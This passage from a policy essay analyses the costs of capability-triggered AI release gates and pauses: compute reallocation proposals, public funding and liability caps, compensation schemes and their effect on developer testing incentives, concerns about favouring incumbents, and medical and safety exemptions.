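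*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyzes a similar scheme for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. Selected defenders get it first, and everyone else waits until a fixed window closes. The benefit depends on how quickly the defenders put the model to use. If they need three months on average, and the time varies randomly as the paper assumes, they have a 63 percent chance of finishing within a three-month window and an 86 percent chance within six months. A longer window protects more people but makes everyone else wait longer.

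Customers can also give up computing power for safety work. Gan points out that taking it from capability research instead would eventually hurt them too, because it would delay later models. If completing the period of rapid progress would greatly improve customers' services, that delay would hurt them more than giving up some computing power now, so customers are the better source. If it would improve their services less, the developer should take computing power from capability research too.

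In Gan's main scenario, safety research funded this way cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. But Gan compares the two sources only by how much service customers lose and doesn't ask whether it is fair for customers to bear that loss. A 51 percent chance of catastrophe is also far too high for the scheme to replace a gate.

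In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies shift computing power from capability research to serving customers and to safety and other non-capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Users would have more service now but wait longer for better models, and the developer could keep earning money. Independent auditors would check how each company used its computing power.

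Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a related rule that sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. At the extreme, requiring all computing power to be used for customers would amount to pausing progress at the frontier.

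Moving computing power this way seems fairer to users than making them wait for a finished model, because they get something in exchange. One danger is that a company could spend the extra revenue on chips and race faster once the cap ends.

### What the public might pay

The public gets most of the added safety, so it has a reason to help pay. Public funding is easiest to justify for testing by a government agency, which Amodei's June proposal would allow. It would make the testers less dependent on the companies they judge. The test results would also help people other than the developer, such as officials preparing for biological attacks.

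The state could go further and repay half of what the developer and its users lose, so that the public would bear 55 of the 100. Such repayment is hard to justify for the richest companies. Hot Air put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, and few taxpayers would want to compensate its shareholders for losses on a dangerous product. Helping a small hospital that depended on the model would be easier to defend.

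Governments can also take on part of the risk of harm. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the United States has limited liability for Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers, and he thinks such limits have helped innovation. A government might offer AI companies a similar limit, with private insurance covering damage up to a fixed amount and public money above it. Victims of a very large accident would then be more likely to be paid, since no developer could cover the damage alone.

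This kind of insurance can give a developer a reason to ignore a gate. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to pay for the full harm of 300 would hold the model and lose 60. If the law capped its liability at 50, it would lose less by releasing the model, and taxpayers or victims would bear the rest. A government that offers such protection should therefore withdraw it from any developer that releases a model while the gate is closed.

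### How compensation affects the search for danger

Compensation for a hold also affects what a developer does beforehand. Suppose a developer's next model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. The developer can spend 9 on safeguards in advance, which cuts its loss from a hold from 60 to 15. Or it can avoid a hold by testing too lightly to find the capability that would trigger it, but then it expects to pay 30 in damages if the model is dangerous. The table gives the developer's expected cost for each choice.

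| Share of its loss from the hold that the developer gets back | Prepare and test properly | Test properly without preparing | Avoid finding the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 30 | 15 |
| 40% | 13.5 | 18 | 15 |
| All | 9 | 0 | 15 |

With no compensation, the developer does best by avoiding the trigger. With full compensation, it tests properly because a hold costs it nothing, but for the same reason it doesn't prepare. At 40 percent, it both tests properly and prepares. In this example, any share between 20 and 60 percent has that result, but with other numbers there may be no such share. For instance, if the developer expected damages below 24, at every share it would prefer either to avoid the trigger or to test without preparing.

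A fixed payment is safer than a percentage. Suppose the developer gets 6 whenever an independent test closes the gate, however long the hold lasts. Preparing and testing properly still costs it 13.5, but testing without preparing now costs 27, because it must pay for every extra week itself. The payment has to stay below 15, the amount a well-prepared developer loses from a hold, or companies could profit from setting off triggers.

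Stronger liability could make the payment unnecessary. If the developer expected to pay 40 in damages for releasing a dangerous model, avoiding the trigger would cost it 20, and it would prefer to prepare and test properly even without compensation. Paying developers to find danger is therefore most useful where victims are unlikely to win in court. Good outside testing has a similar effect, because a developer can't avoid the trigger by testing poorly if outside testers would find the dangerous capability anyway.

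### Do these rules favour incumbents?

The businesses with most to lose from a slowdown may be those trying to catch up. NPR quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which builds open-source AI and is backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and expects whoever has the strongest model to dominate the market if the industry freezes. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, says a slowdown that companies coordinate privately would "lock in the advantage" of the few labs that already have the most computing power and money. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

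These complaints are strongest against a freeze that stops everyone at once, whereas a capability-triggered gate stops the leader first. If OpenAI held a model for ten weeks while Bellamy's institute carried on, its lead could shrink from 26 weeks to 16. The institute would eventually reach the same gate, but by then other developers might have worked out how to build the safeguards.

Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small firms. If the tests and safeguards needed to pass a gate cost $50 million, that is 0.1 percent of a year's revenue for a company earning $50 billion, and 10 percent for one earning $500 million. Leading developers could reduce this disadvantage by publishing their safety methods, and Amodei says he wants other companies to adopt Anthropic's. A law could also require large developers to license important safeguards at a low price.

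Size thresholds also protect small firms, though critics dispute how well. Hot Air published the objection that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Today's leading models are trained with about a hundred times as much, and the thresholds in the California and New York laws are ten times higher than Anthropic's. The criticism is fair on compute alone, but the company-size test in Anthropic's published proposal would exempt most start-ups regardless of what they trained. Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

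Ball and Ramakrishnan give a separate reason for aiming rules at large developers. Much of a modern system's ability comes from its tools and the computing power behind it, so a rule based on the training of one model can quickly become outdated. Regulating the company avoids that problem, but exempting small firms can still leave a dangerous model uncovered, since a firm's limited means don't make its model safer. Lawmakers could exempt small firms from fees and pool contributions while still requiring them to stop if a test finds a dangerous ability. A start-up's limited means are also a good reason to help it pay for safeguards.

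Hot Air suspects a deeper conflict of interest, arguing that Amodei wants the law to slow his competitors and that the outside evaluators are only legally independent of Anthropic, because of shared funding and personal ties. The licences that Amodei proposes for private evaluators could require them to disclose their funding and bar them from assessing a company that had paid for their work. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason not to let the company choose who enforces it, though that interest doesn't show that the rule is bad.

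### Exemptions for safety and medical work

An exemption reduces the cost of a pause, but it also changes who bears it. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself decides which safety work is exempt from its 14-day waiting period. If a developer could relabel a third of its paused work as safety research, its loss might fall from 60 to 40, while a rival that applied the exemption honestly would still lose 60. Exemptions should therefore require an outside evaluator's approval, preferably before the pause starts.

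Medical exemptions are appealing because delay may harm patients or lead to their deaths. They work best when the danger has little to do with medicine. If a gate closes because a model is too good at cyberattacks, the developer can give approved medical researchers a version that refuses such work. If the gate closes because the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the dangerous knowledge and the useful knowledge may be nearly the same. The exemption would then need much stricter conditions, such as supervised access in a secure laboratory. The rules could entirely exclude models trained only for a medical task, provided they can't do anything dangerous.

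### People who would have benefited first

A pause delays advances that were due soon more than those due later. In the equations of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan lets computing power keep growing while a developer is stopped, so research moves faster when it restarts. Suppose effective research effort doubles every year. A one-year pause then delays an advance that was due immediately by a full year, one due in a year by about seven months, and one due in three years by only about two months. The people who would have benefited soonest therefore bear the longest delay.

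Money is poor compensation for someone who dies waiting, so shortening other delays makes more sense. In his June essay, Amodei says medical regulators should prepare for the larger number of drugs that AI may help discover by accepting computer predictions in place of some slow experiments, once those predictions work. He notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. He doesn't propose this change as compensation for a pause, but it could serve that purpose. Cutting 2 percent from a process of seven and a half years would save nearly eight weeks, more than the six-week minimum by which Anthropic delayed its next model. That would help patients waiting for a new drug, but only early access would help someone who needed the model itself during the hold.
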